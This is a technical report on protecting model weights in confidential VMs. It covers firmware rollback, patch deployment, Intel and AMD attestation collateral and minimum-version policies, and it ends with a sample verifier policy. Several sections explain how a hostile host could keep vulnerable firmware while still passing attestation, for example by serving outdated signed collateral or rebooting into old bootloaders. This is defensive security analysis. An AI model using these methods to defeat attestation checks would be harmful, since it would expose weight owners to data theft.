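Intel used version-dependent keys before AMD did. *TEE*, an Intel presentation (Anati, 2016), describes the method for SGX. When a fix raises the security version number (SVN) of the microcode or certain other firmware, the chip derives new keys from its root key with a one-way function. An enclave can use one of these, a sealing key, to encrypt data for storage. The updated system can still compute older sealing keys, so the enclave can read its data after an update, but a system with older firmware cannot compute newer ones.

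The chip also gets a new provisioning key, which it uses to identify itself to Intel. In the 2016 design, after every such update, the chip had to register a new attestation key with Intel's server before it could sign at the new level. Those signatures used a scheme called EPID that hid which chip had signed.

Intel has since moved to ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. The SGX enclave that signs quotes creates its own signing key, and the platform certifies it with a provisioning certification key. The certification key depends on both the chip's secret and the platform's TCB level, and Intel issues a separate certificate for each level. A chip with old microcode can't produce the certification key for the patched level, just as old AMD firmware can't produce a newer VCEK. An SGX enclave also signs TDX quotes, so confidential VMs get the same protection. TDX quotes list the TDX module's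 SVN separately, so a verifier can spot an old module on a chip whose microcode is up to date.

Intel processors also block some rollbacks directly. When the host tries to load microcode on a running processor, the processor refuses it if its security version number (SVN) is lower than that of the microcode already in place. A host may still be able to load an older release that has the same SVN.

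### What a reboot can undo

The rules about committed versions apply to updates that the host requests while an AMD server is running. When the server restarts, the security processor loads its software from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. The host controls the contents of that chip and can write an old BIOS image to it through the server's remote-management controller.

The boot ROM on the EPYC 7003 accepts old bootloaders. Shen and Qin wrote a bootloader from an early release to the flash memory, then used a flaw in the chip's firmware decryption to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had fixed that flaw in later releases, but it can't add a rollback check to these chips because the boot ROM can't be changed. Any host with an EPYC 7003 server can therefore return to the vulnerable bootloader, however many updates it has committed to.

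But the old bootloader receives only the secret for its old version. AMD raised the bootloader's SVN when it dealt with the flaw, so the code Shen and Qin ran could not sign as the fixed version by this route. They judged the measure cryptographically effective, and defeating it took a separate attack on the root secret. They tested only the EPYC 7003, so their result does not show whether newer generations would refuse an old bootloader.

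Microcode is even easier to roll back. A processor loses its microcode updates when it loses power, and the BIOS has to reload them at the next start. An older BIOS image can therefore bring back older microcode. Intel's check probably doesn't prevent this unless the chip also stores a permanent minimum version, because the newer microcode is no longer there to compare against. The older microcode would still lower the TCB level, which would change the certification key.

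For a weight owner, a rollback by reboot is less dangerous than one under a running VM. The reboot destroys the VM and the key that encrypted its memory. The host then has to start a new VM, which needs the decryption key for the weights again. If the VM has to get that key from the owner, the owner can request a new report and see the old firmware version.

That safeguard disappears if the VM can restart without contacting the owner. For example, the VM might store the weights' decryption key on disk, encrypted with a key from the processor, much as an SGX enclave uses a sealing key. AMD lets a VM choose which TCB version goes into the processor's key, up to the committed version. If the VM chooses the patched version, older firmware should not be able to recreate that key. If it chooses an older version, the host might be able to reboot into flawed firmware and recover the decryption key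 without the owner ever seeing a report.

### Blocking a rollback and revealing it

AMD and Intel each use a mixture of two defences. A chip can refuse to run an older version, or it can run the older version but sign with a different key so that a verifier can tell:

| Component | Does the chip block older versions? | How can a verifier tell? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD bootloader | Not on the EPYC 7003, where a reboot can restore one | The chip signs with an older key |
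| AMD SEV-SNP firmware | Yes, below the committed version while the server runs | The chip signs with an older key |
| AMD microcode | Probably not across a reboot | The lowest patch level on any core affects the key |
| Intel microcode | Yes, if the SVN is lower and the server is running; probably not across a reboot | The chip uses an older certification key |

Blocking rollbacks works even if nobody checks the firmware version, but hosts have good reasons to go back to an earlier one. An update can crash servers or break other software, and AMD allows provisional updates so that a host can reverse one that causes problems. A permanent minimum version in the chip's fuses would remove that option, and nobody could correct a mistake. The code that blocks rollbacks may also have flaws, and if it is in the boot ROM, the vendor can't repair it on chips it has already sold.

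A signed report of the firmware version does not restrict what the host runs, but it is informative even without the host's cooperation. This suits a weight owner who can withhold the decryption key. The report protects the owner less once the key is inside the VM, because the owner can learn about a later rollback only by requesting another report. AMD's block on live rollbacks partly addresses this, provided the host has committed the fix.

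Customers who don't use attestation get no benefit from a versioned key. Shen and Qin point out that someone could tamper with an EPYC 7003 server before delivery and install the old bootloader with malicious code, and the machine would still start normally. A buyer who never requests an attestation report would not see the old version. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation chips have the same boot ROM weakness but no versioned key, so their owners could not check the version. For these users, AMD recommends rewriting the flash memory with an official firmware image.

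## What must the host do to install a fix?

A chip can sign as the fixed version only after somebody installs the fix, and several organisations have to act first. On 12 August 2025, for example, Intel disclosed flaws in code that checks a server's configuration before TDX can start. On 4th-generation Xeon chips, the fix was new microcode that had to arrive in a BIOS image. Six steps had to happen before that microcode changed a weight owner's attestation report, and each could stall.

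1. Intel writes the microcode and gives it to server manufacturers. Intel sets the timetable, and it may not even assess processors that are past the end of their servicing period.
2. Each manufacturer builds the microcode into a BIOS image for its own server models. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, customers get this image from the manufacturer, so a slow manufacturer delays even an honest host.
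3. The host tests the image and writes it to the server's flash memory. It can take as long as it likes.
4. The host reboots the server, which keeps running the old firmware until then. A reboot ends every VM on the machine, so tenants may press the host to postpone it. The weight owner could be one of them. If it has forbidden migration, as Swidowski and colleagues advised, the host can't move its VM elsewhere first.
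5. Intel issues certificates for the new version, and the host collects them. Intel made them available on the day of disclosure, but a host that keeps using an old certificate can make a patched server look unpatched.
6. The VM requests a new report, and the verifier checks it against an updated policy. This step belongs to the weight owner, who can also be slow.

The host can start work on a fix long before the public hears of the flaw. Between September and December 2025, Intel supplied TDX modules that fixed the five flaws from Google's review, and it disclosed the flaws in February 2026. Swidowski and colleagues explain that each cloud provider needs several months to test such a fix and roll it out safely. That is a good reason for secrecy when the host is honest, but a hostile host could use the same months to compare the new module with the old one, work out the flaw, and exploit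 it before its tenants know it exists.

### Intel's kinds of update

Some Intel fixes don't need a new BIOS or a reboot. Intel classifies each fix by what the host has to do:

| Update | What the host does | Does the server have to reboot? |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode that must come with the BIOS | Installs a new BIOS | Yes |
| Authenticated code module, a signed program that the processor checks before running it | Installs a new BIOS | Yes, and the power must go off |
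| Microcode that the operating system can load | Loads it on every core, then refreshes the version used in attestation | Not if the host's software supports the refresh |
| TDX module | Loads a new module through the hypervisor | Not if the hypervisor supports TD-preserving updates |
| Intel's own SGX enclaves, such as the one that signs quotes | Replaces and restarts the enclave | No |

Intel's table for 4th-generation Xeon servers lists 16 groups of flaws from February 2024 to February 2026. Eight needed a new TDX module, six needed a new BIOS, and two needed microcode that the operating system could load. A host could therefore have fixed ten of the 16 without updating its BIOS.

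The type of update also affects how believable a host's excuses are. A host that is late with a BIOS fix may really be waiting for the server manufacturer. It can't use that excuse for a late TDX module update, because Intel publishes the modules on GitHub, where anyone can see when a new one appears.

### Updating while tenants keep running

In a white paper on SGX, Intel (2021) explains why new microcode may not show up in attestation straight away. The processor records its microcode version when software first uses SGX after a reboot. Newer microcode that the host loads later takes effect but doesn't change the recorded version. An enclave that was already running could have lost its secrets under the old microcode, so Intel requires attestation to reflect the oldest microcode under which any enclave has run since the reboot.

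Before 2021, only another reboot could update the record. Intel then added an instruction, EUPDATESVN. The host loads the new microcode on every core, shuts down all enclaves, clears the memory they used and executes the instruction. The processor checks that no enclave memory is still in use, creates a fresh key for protecting that memory, and adopts the new version. The host can then restart the enclaves. This process interrupts SGX tenants, but the server stays up. If the host's operating system doesn't support EUPDATESVN, the host has to reboot and load the microcode before the first enclave starts.

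The host can update the TDX module without shutting down tenants' VMs. Intel calls this a TD-preserving update, where TD stands for trust domain, its term for a confidential VM. The hypervisor pauses all VMs and shuts down the old module. A separate protected loader installs the new module, which takes over the saved state, and the VMs resume. Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, submitted this feature for the Linux kernel in June 2026. Until then, according to Gao (2026), in *[PATCH v9 00/23] Runtime TDX module update support*, updating the module required a reboot.

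A careful host may still prefer to reboot. If a TD-preserving update fails, for instance because an administrator chose an incompatible module, every confidential VM on the server terminates and the host has to reboot anyway. The new module must be compatible with the processor, the kernel, the loader and the module already running, so the host may have to install an intermediate release first. The host can also install only a limited number of these updates between reboots.

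Gao (2026) explains in *x86/virt/tdx* that a module loaded by the kernel leaves the BIOS flash unchanged and disappears at the next reboot. The BIOS then loads its own copy, which may be older. A power cut can therefore undo the fix accidentally, unless the host also updates the BIOS or reloads the newer module after every reboot.

### AMD's three routes

On AMD servers, a BIOS image can carry fixes for all the firmware components the weight owner depends on. Installing the image is slow for the same reasons as on Intel servers.

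The second route replaces the SEV firmware while the server runs. The hypervisor passes the new image to the security processor, which checks the signature and swaps the firmware without stopping the confidential VMs. The update command accepts only SEV firmware, so it can't update the security processor's bootloader or operating system.

Each SEV firmware release also specifies the oldest version from which a host can upgrade live. A host that has fallen too far behind must shut down SEV-SNP first, and its tenants lose their VMs. Putting off one update can therefore make the next one more disruptive. If the new firmware detects that it can't run safely, it tries to restore the previous version. If that fails, AMD recommends a reboot.

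The third route is to have the operating system load the microcode. Linux normally does this early in start-up, so the host must reboot the server but doesn't need a new BIOS. Linux can also load microcode on a running server, in which case the version in the attestation report rises only when every core has the new microcode.

### Who commits an AMD update

Only the hypervisor can commit a provisional SEV firmware update. The Linux kernel document *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* lists the commit among the hypervisor's commands, and AMD's version of the command has no field for a tenant to approve or demand the commit. The host can also set an option that commits the new firmware as soon as it is installed.

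A host that never commits a provisional release keeps signing as the old version and can go back to the old firmware, but it can't install anything newer than the provisional release. If researchers find a flaw in that release, the host must commit the release before it can install a fix, or else stay vulnerable.

An honest cloud company may delay the commit to test the new firmware or, if it signs reports with a VLEK (a key AMD issues to the company), to put off replacing that key. The firmware deletes the VLEK when a commit changes the reported version. The company must then get a replacement from AMD and load it before VMs can use a VLEK again.

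### When a patch is slow to appear

On Intel servers, a tenant may not see a microcode fix that the host has already installed. Swidowski and colleagues point out that after a runtime microcode update, TDX reports continue to show the old version until the host restarts the SGX enclave that signs them, probably because of Intel's rule about the oldest microcode. The VM gets no notice that it could request a better report after the restart, or that its TCB has changed after a migration. Swidowski and colleagues call this a critical gap, because tenants have to trust the provider to update on time.

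The delay makes a patched machine look unpatched, so it does not trick a strict verifier into releasing a key. A weight owner can also have its VM request a report every hour instead of waiting for a notice. These reports would show the new version soon after it became visible, but they would not show when the host loaded the microcode or whether the host used the flaw beforehand. The delay is most serious for a VM that already holds the weights when a flaw becomes public. The host then controls both when the fix arrives and when the owner can confirm it.

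A TDX quote contains the TDX module's version from when the VM started and its current version. A runtime update changes only the current version. A verifier that checks only the launch version will keep rejecting the VM after the host has fixed the module, and one that checks only the current version can miss an old launch version, as can happen on AMD servers. Starting a new VM brings both versions up to date but causes an interruption.

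### Honest hosts with outdated reports

An operator can follow the instructions and still fail attestation. In *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*, a thread on Intel's support forum, CLauverjat describes a Dell server that had its BIOS updates and ran microcode revision 0x37b, higher than the 0x375 Intel required. The verifier still classed the server as out of date. The server's certificate listed version 11 of one component, and the current version was 13.

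The operator eventually found a BIOS option that resets SGX to its factory state. After a reboot, the out-of-date error was gone, but the server had also lost its sealing keys. This operator had nothing important encrypted with them, but another might have had to choose between losing data and failing attestation. Intel's support article *Encountered Error* recommends the same reset, which suggests that other servers were affected too.

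AMD servers have similar problems. Red Hat's *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* is a bug report about a test server from AMD's EPYC 7003 ("Milan") generation. When the server started, Linux upgraded its SEV firmware from release 1.55.17 to 1.55.29, which contains AMD's firmware fix for the microcode-signature flaw. The server was then running SEV-SNP firmware version 24 (0x18 in hexadecimal) but still reported version 23, probably because nobody had committed the update. A weight owner who required 0x18 would have rejected the server.

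That server's log also shows that Linux had loaded only microcode 0xD5, although AMD's fix required 0xDB as well as the firmware update. The testers did not raise this second problem. If someone had committed the firmware at that point, the server would have reported the firmware version that AMD lists for the fix without having the microcode that blocks the attack.

An update can also make a VM on an honest host look tampered with. Hansen (2025), in *Re*, a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, discusses a warning that a TDX module update might corrupt a VM's software fingerprint if the host is still building that VM. The owner would see a mismatched fingerprint and might reasonably suspect an attack. In Gao's later version of the update feature, the kernel refuses an update that would conflict with a VM build in progress.

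These cases show that failure to patch is weak evidence of bad intent, since the Dell operator and the Red Hat testers were both trying to get the new version to appear. They don't show how often updates fail for honest hosts. A host's response to a complaint is better evidence. Once the weight owner points out the missing commit or the BIOS option, an honest host can usually correct it at the next maintenance window. A host that still reports the old version months later is harder to excuse, although it may have found another genuine bug to blame.

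Rejecting the Red Hat server would have been right even though its testers were honest, because the server lacked part of the fix.

### Could the weight owner install the fix itself?

The weight owner can't install any of these updates from inside a confidential VM. Writing a new BIOS requires access to the server's flash memory. Only the host's operating system can load microcode for the physical processor, and only the hypervisor can replace the TDX module. Intel advises hosts to block tenants' VMs from using EUPDATESVN, which is sensible, since the instruction requires shutting down everyone's enclaves. AMD's specification lists nine kinds of message that a VM can send to the SEV firmware, for purposes such as requesting a report, deriving a key or moving the VM, but none installs or commits firmware.

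A weight owner could install more fixes itself if it rented a bare-metal server, which is a whole server without the host's hypervisor. In their tests on a bare-metal server from Google Cloud, Swidowski and colleagues could run the privileged instructions that control the TDX module. With that access, a weight owner could in principle load new microcode and TDX modules on an Intel server, or install and commit SEV firmware on an AMD one. This would have been enough to fix ten of the 16 groups of flaws on 4th-generation Xeon servers.

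The other six needed a new BIOS, which a server rental company would normally control. The host could also reboot the machine from an older BIOS image or start its own hypervisor on it, so even on bare metal the weight owner would need a fresh attestation report before sending the decryption key.

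## How does a remote owner enforce a minimum version?

A fresh report gives the weight owner a set of version numbers, and someone must then decide whether they are high enough. Intel publishes signed data that a verifier can use to make this decision, but with the default settings the result can be a year out of date. AMD publishes minimum versions in its security bulletins and leaves customers to check the reported numbers against them.

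### How a verifier grades an Intel machine

For Intel chips, the most important piece of verification collateral is a signed file called TCB Info. It lists the TCB levels for one processor model, newest first. Each level sets a minimum SVN for every component. The appraisal has four steps:

1. The verifier checks the quote's signature, then reads the machine's SVNs from the quote and from the certificate that Intel issued for the chip.
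2. It compares those SVNs with the newest level. If any SVN is too low, the verifier moves down to the next level and tries again, until it finds one that the machine fully meets.
3. It reads off what Intel has attached to that level: a status, a TCB date and the identifiers of any relevant security advisories.
4. The weight owner's policy accepts or rejects the machine on that basis.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

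| TCB level | Microcode SVN | TDX module SVN | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 13 | 6 | UpToDate |
| Middle | 13 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| Oldest | 11 | 4 | OutOfDate |

A machine with microcode 13 and TDX module 5 is at the middle level. A machine with microcode 12 and TDX module 6 is at the oldest level despite its new module, because its microcode is too old for the other two levels.

The TCB date is when Intel published the TCB level. If a later TCB recovery doesn't affect a machine, Intel recertifies the machine's existing level under the new date. So if the verifier is using current collateral, an old date means the machine lacks a fix.

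Intel's documentation describes six statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Risk of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that the collateral requires | The collateral may not require the latest fixes |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but software inside the VM must protect itself against some flaws | The VM may lack those protections |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a hardware setting may leave a flaw open | The host controls the setting |
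| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| OutOfDate | At least one required fix is missing | The host may be able to use a published flaw |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | A fix is missing and a setting needs attention | The host may have two ways in |

Intel points out that the collateral can't show whether the software inside an enclave has the protections it needs. This is a minor problem for a weight owner, who chooses the VM's software and can check its fingerprint in the attestation report.

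ConfigurationNeeded is harder to interpret. Intel's list of settings that trigger it for SGX includes simultaneous multithreading, integrated graphics and an unlocked register that controls the processor's voltage. Turning off multithreading can make a server slower, so an honest host may well leave it on. The owner should look up the advisory behind the status before accepting the machine.

Some owners will also want to tolerate certain missing fixes, and Intel offers sample policies for this. One accepts a machine only if all its advisories are on an approved list, and another rejects it if any are on a banned list. Both policies need a complete list of the machine's advisories, which Intel's verification library did not supply for about a year.

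From November 2024, the library left out advisories that Intel had filed under the TDX module. In an example from Intel, the library returned only five of the seven advisories that applied to an out-of-date machine. One of the missing two concerned a way around TDX's defence against single-stepping, in which a hypervisor interrupts a VM after each instruction to spy on it. A machine whose only serious flaw was in the TDX module could have passed either sample policy. According to Intel, the status and the TCB date stayed accurate throughout, so a policy that required UpToDate was unaffected. Intel fixed the library in late 2025.

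A third sample policy gives each TCB level a lifetime of seven months, during which an out-of-date machine still passes. The seven months run from when Intel published the machine's old level, not from when it disclosed the new flaw, so the grace period varies. A machine with the August 2025 fixes would have had 30 days to install the February 2026 fixes, while one with the May 2025 fixes would have had four months to install the August fixes. An owner who wants the same grace period every time has to count from disclosure.

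### When Intel stops servicing a processor

Intel withdraws support for a processor in two stages. At the first, "end of servicing updates", most customers stop receiving fixes, though Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. At the second, "end of servicing lifetime", Intel also stops assessing the processor for new flaws.

After each stage, a marker appears in TCB Info alongside the advisory identifiers. The first is INTEL-DOC-10000, and a weight owner who sees it should ask whether the host has paid for extended servicing. The second is INTEL-DOC-10001. Intel gives no positive status to a processor with this marker, however carefully the host has patched it.

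Intel adds both markers late, at the first TCB recovery after the relevant date, and it aims for two recoveries a year. A verifier that uses Intel's default collateral then waits another 12 months. A processor could therefore count as up to date for about 18 months after Intel stopped looking for flaws in it. The owner can avoid this by keeping its own list of end-of-servicing dates, which Intel publishes in its support knowledge base.

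### Why an up-to-date machine may lack recent fixes

UpToDate means the machine meets the newest level in whichever edition of the collateral the verifier used. Intel offers several editions at once. If a verifier sets the "update" option in its request to "early", it gets the newest edition from the day Intel discloses the flaws. If it sets the option to "standard" or omits it, it gets an edition Intel first published at least 12 months ago.

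| TCB recovery | Available as "early" | Becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 November 2024 | November 2025 |
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Recovery 21 covers the TDX flaws found in Google and Intel's joint review, including the migration flaw. On 6 December 2026, 299 days after disclosure, a default verifier still does not require the fix. For 4th-generation Xeon servers, Intel lists version 1.5.16 of the TDX module for recovery 20 and version 1.5.24 for recovery 21. A host that stopped updating at 1.5.16 can still exploit the migration flaw, and a default verifier will report its server as up to date.

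Even early collateral can lag behind Intel's disclosures. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a Xeon 6 flaw that could leak data from machines using TDX, and released new microcode for it. Intel says in the advisory that it plans a TCB recovery, but gives no date. It disclosed three TDX module flaws on the same day. Until a recovery also covers those flaws, a server with module 1.5.28 can meet every requirement in the collateral and still be vulnerable to them.

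A verifier can check whether Intel has published a later recovery by downloading Intel's list of recoveries and looking for a TDX entry above 21. Any later recovery would have its own 12-month delay, so it would not change what a default verifier requires in December 2026. Some fixes may never reach the collateral, since Intel raises the required TCB level only "in most cases".

The weight owner can partly fill this gap by setting its own minimum for the TDX module's SVN as soon as Intel releases a fixed module, if Intel raised the SVN. Enforcing a minimum microcode version is harder, because Intel issues the certificates for a new microcode level as part of a recovery. For the Xeon 6 flaw, the owner probably has to wait for the recovery or trust the host's claim that it has installed the fix.

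### How a host can exploit old collateral

An owner who wants early collateral can still receive an older edition. Intel signs both editions, so checking the signature doesn't distinguish them. Checking the expiry date doesn't either, because although each copy expires after 30 days, Intel issues fresh copies of the older edition for as long as it is the default.

The host may also supply the collateral. Intel's terms of use don't allow production systems to request collateral from Intel's servers each time they need it, so somebody has to run a cache. In its setup guide, Intel tells the infrastructure provider to do this.

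Suppose a host wants to stay on TDX module 1.5.16. Once a month, it downloads the default edition of the collateral from Intel and puts it in the cache. The owner's verifier requests collateral from the cache and receives that edition, which has a valid signature and has not expired. The server meets the newest level listed in that edition, so every check works as designed and the verdict is UpToDate without the host forging anything.

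Beekman (2025) describes in *Act now* how this problem grew. At first, the valid editions were at most six weeks apart, so a host gained little by choosing the older one. Intel then kept an outdated edition valid until six months after disclosure for the recovery of 12 March 2024, and until 12 months after disclosure for the recovery of 12 November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software and has a commercial interest in the warning, but Intel's own documents show much the same change. In an older guide, Intel says that default collateral follows disclosure by six to eight weeks, and in the current one it gives 12 months.

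Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024, and Intel released a remedy in April 2025. Every edition of the collateral contains a TCB evaluation data number, which Intel raises at each recovery. Intel now publishes a signed list of the recent numbers, so a verifier can compare the number in the edition it received with the newest one on the list. A verifier that requires number 21 will reject an edition numbered 20 from the host, no matter how recently Intel signed it.

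The list is less useful if it also comes from the host's cache, because the host could keep serving an old list until it expires. An owner can download the list from Intel without involving the host, or set a minimum number in its policy by hand. A minimum set by hand works even when the verifier can't reach Intel, but somebody has to remember to raise it.

An owner can also use the numbers to choose a deadline between zero and 12 months, as Scott_R_Intel describes in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, an announcement on Intel's support forum. On 1 March 2026, early collateral required fixes that Intel had disclosed 19 days before. Standard collateral still came from recovery 18, so it did not require fixes disclosed in May 2025. An owner who wanted to give hosts six months could have requested number 20, from August 2025.

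A verifier also has to enforce the collateral's expiry date. Intel's verification library can accept expired collateral, and Intel's older guide suggests doing so to lengthen a grace period. If a verifier accepts expired collateral and ignores the evaluation number, the host can supply collateral of any age.

### Why Intel allows a year

Intel's main concern is that customers will lose service. If every unpatched machine became OutOfDate on the day of disclosure, a company that relies on attestation might have to turn away a large share of its users. This was especially worrying with the early, anonymous form of SGX attestation, because the machines often belonged to people whom the service provider did not control and could not ask to update.

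Cloud companies need time to patch. Some customers wanted to allow them a long grace period, some a short one and some none, but Intel's original attestation service could apply only one policy to everybody. Separate editions let each customer choose.

Early collateral can also contain mistakes. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* reported that Intel's service required a BIOS update for one flaw, although microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. A host that used the quicker microcode fix could have failed early verification until Intel corrected the error. Customers on the default setting did not have this problem, because Intel had a year to find the mistake before it reached them.

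These are good reasons to offer a grace period, but they don't explain why customers who make no choice should get the longest one. Beekman considers 12 months much longer than normal patching times. Intel's own verification service, Trust Authority, applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. A weight owner who deals with a few known hosts can ask each of them for a maintenance date, so it has little use for a default that suits anonymous machines. If Intel makes a mistake in the early collateral, the owner may lose service for a while but not the weights.

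### Setting minimums for AMD machines

An AMD certificate lets a verifier confirm which firmware version signed a report, but not whether that version is safe. AMD publishes the minimum safe versions in security bulletins, and the weight owner has to copy them into its own policy. The owner has no 12-month default to avoid, but it will keep accepting vulnerable machines if it misses a bulletin.

The minimums depend on the processor family. These are the SEV-SNP firmware versions that AMD (2026) gives for two flaws in its February bulletin:

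| Flaw | EPYC 7003 | EPYC 9004 ("Genoa") | EPYC 9005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can downgrade the firmware (CVE-2025-52536) | 0x1A | 0x19 | 0x02 |
| Attacker can write to the Reverse Map Table during start-up (CVE-2025-29939) | 0x1B | 0x1B | 0x04 |

Version numbers from different families are not comparable. An EPYC 9005 server at 0x05 has the fix for Fabricked, while an EPYC 9004 server at 0x1B does not, even though its number is much larger. An owner who required 0x1C on every server would reject the fixed 9005 server, and one who required 0x05 would accept very old firmware on the other two families.

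Minimum microcode versions differ even within a processor family. For another flaw in the bulletin, one EPYC 9004 variant needs microcode 0x56 and another needs 0x51. A server that reports 0x51 could therefore be patched or vulnerable, so the verifier has to know exactly which variant the server uses.

A host may have a genuine reason to resist one of these minimums. AMD's fix for the same flaw, CVE-2025-48514, disables SEV-ES, an older form of VM protection, on any server with SEV-SNP enabled. A host with other customers who still use SEV-ES would first have to move them to different servers. A weight owner could reasonably ask for servers of its own.

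A firmware version number does not always show whether a fix is active. For a flaw in the IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a server's devices can reach, AMD's bulletin lists a minimum firmware version, a mitigation bit and an operating-system update. The firmware alone probably doesn't activate the fix, so a host could install it, skip the operating-system update and still pass a version check. The verifier should be able to tell that the fix is inactive from the mitigation bit, which the firmware includes in the signed report. For the EPYC 9005, the bulletin assigns bits to four more fixes.

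AMD released fixes for the physical attack on its security processor to EPYC servers in late 2025 and disclosed the attack in August 2026. On the EPYC 7003, the package that contains the fix does not raise the bootloader's version, so AMD tells customers to check bit 5 of Platform Info, a separate field in the attestation report.

These bits are weaker evidence than a version number. The signing key depends on the version but not on the bits, so a host that has taken control of the firmware could set the bits falsely. The verifier should therefore check the version first and rely on the bits only if that version has no known flaw that would give a host such control. On the EPYC 7003, this doesn't work for the fix against the physical attack, because the bootloader has the same version with and without the fix. The bit can still expose a host that has simply not installed the update.

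AMD also revises its bulletins. In April 2026, it added or corrected mitigation bits in its February bulletin, so an owner who had copied the table when it was first published would have needed to update their policy.

### A sample policy

The policy below covers both vendors. The owner's key server runs it whenever a VM requests the key that decrypts the weights, and can run it again while the VM is running. The 30-day grace period is an example.

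```
GRACE_DAYS = 30

TDX_MODULE_MINIMUM = for each Intel chip, the SVN of the first
                     module that fixes the August 2026 flaws

AMD_MINIMUM =
    EPYC 7003:  firmware 0x1D, microcode 0xDE, no mitigation bits
    EPYC 9004:  firmware 0x1C, microcode 0x56, mitigation bit 0
    EPYC 9005:  firmware 0x05, microcode 0x51, mitigation bits 1, 2, 4, 5

decide(report, random_number):
    REJECT if the signature does not lead back to Intel or AMD
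    REJECT if the report does not contain random_number
    REJECT if the software fingerprint is not on the approved list
    REJECT if the VM permits debug mode or migration
    if the chip is from Intel:  return check_intel(report)
    if the chip is from AMD:    return check_amd(report)
    REJECT

check_intel(report):
    REJECT if the chip is past its end-of-servicing date

    list = Intel's TDX evaluation data numbers, from the owner's cache
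    REJECT if list has expired or its signature is invalid
    required = highest number on list that is at least GRACE_DAYS old

    collateral = TCB Info for this chip, from the owner's cache
    REJECT if collateral has expired or its signature is invalid
    REJECT if the number in collateral is not equal to required

    for each module SVN in (SVN at launch, SVN now):
        REJECT if module SVN < TDX_MODULE_MINIMUM for this chip
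        status = grade(report, module SVN, collateral)
        if status is UpToDate:
            continue
        if status is SWHardeningNeeded
           and the approved software has the protections:
            continue
        REJECT
    ACCEPT

check_amd(report):
    minimum = entry in AMD_MINIMUM for this exact chip
    REJECT if there is no entry
    for each version set in (reported version, launch version):
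        REJECT if any component is below minimum
    REJECT if a required mitigation bit was off at launch or is off now
    REJECT if Platform Info bit 5 is off
    ACCEPT
```

The Intel half of the policy never accepts a machine with the status OutOfDate, and it creates the grace period by choosing which edition of the collateral to use. With a 30-day grace period, recovery 21 became mandatory on 12 March 2026, a date that both the owner and the host could have worked out on the day of disclosure. On 6 December, the policy rejects a 4th-generation Xeon server with TDX module 1.5.16, while a default verifier accepts the same server.

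The separate minimum for the TDX module deals with the flaws from August 2026. Without it, a server running module 1.5.28 could pass until a recovery covers those flaws and the grace period ends.

The owner's cache should download the list and the collateral from Intel without going through the host. A daily refresh would comply with the ban on requests at run time and reveal a new recovery within a day.

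The AMD numbers apply to the standard models and would need regular changes. They cover StackWarp, Fabricked and the February bulletin but not Mior or Skyfall, for which AMD released fixes in August 2026. A working policy would also set minimums for the security processor's bootloader and operating system. The policy rejects any new AMD chip until somebody adds it to the table, which is inconvenient but safe.

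An owner may want a manual override for cases like Intel's mistake in recovery 19. However, a hostile host with a believable excuse could talk an employee into using it. Requiring two people to approve each exception, and setting an expiry date for it, would reduce that risk.

### Who should run the verifier?

| Who runs it | Who decides what is acceptable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight owner | The owner | The owner has to maintain the software and keep the minimums current |
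| Chip vendor | The vendor grades the machine, and the owner's policy can decide | An outage at the vendor could stop VMs from getting their key |
| Cloud provider | The provider, unless it accepts the owner's policy | The provider may be the host |
| Independent company | Depends on the service | The owner has to confirm that it checks for old collateral |

If the host ran the verifier, it could approve any machine, so the versioned keys and signed collateral would offer no protection. Relying on a cloud company's verifier is less of a problem when the weights are in another company's data centre.

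For Intel chips, Intel's own verifier, Trust Authority, is a reasonable choice. It returns each machine's status, TCB date and advisories, and lets the owner write rules about them. The owner already has to trust Intel to make the chip and sign its certificates, so using Intel's verifier requires little additional trust.

An independent verifier may use either early or standard collateral, and the owner needs to know which. Automata, for example, supports both early and standard policies, and stores Intel's signed list of evaluation data numbers on a blockchain. Beekman advises customers of verification services to ask whether the service checks the evaluation data number.

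An owner that wants to run its own verifier can start from Intel's verification library or from Trustee, part of the open-source Confidential Containers project. The owner then has full control over deadlines and exceptions, but also has to patch the verifier. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in versions 1.20 to 1.24 of its attestation software, which includes the library. An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account, and Intel warned that it might compromise the integrity of measurements, the fingerprints a verifier uses to recognise approved software. Intel scored the flaw 8.9 out of 10 for severity, higher than the TDX migration flaw.

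On the same day, Intel (2026) issued a second advisory about the library. Versions up to 1.23 left out security-relevant information, which was probably the problem with the missing advisory identifiers. Version 1.24 fixes this but still has the more serious flaw, so an owner needs version 1.25.

For weights in a foreign data centre, the owner's own verifier seems the best option, because it lets the owner choose the deadline and prevent the host from controlling the collateral. For Intel machines, the verifier could also require approval from Trust Authority before releasing the key. A mistake in the owner's policy would then be less likely to expose the weights, though a flaw in code the two verifiers share could still defeat both.

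## How long do machines stay vulnerable after a flaw is disclosed?

The weight owner can raise the minimum firmware version its verifier accepts on the day AMD or Intel discloses a flaw. This doesn't speed up the fix, and every machine may then fail the check until server makers release the update and hosts install it. One study found that a typical manufacturer had a fixed BIOS ready for half its products about 52 days after disclosure. It did not measure how long the machines' owners then took to install it.

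### Which days to count

A fix usually goes through five stages:

1. Researchers report the flaw privately to the chip vendor.
2. The vendor finishes a fix and sends it to server makers.
3. Each server maker publishes a BIOS that contains the fix. Fixes that don't need a new BIOS skip this stage.
4. The host installs the fix.
5. The weight owner's verifier starts rejecting the old version.

Public disclosure has no fixed place in this order. It can come months after the second stage or before the third.

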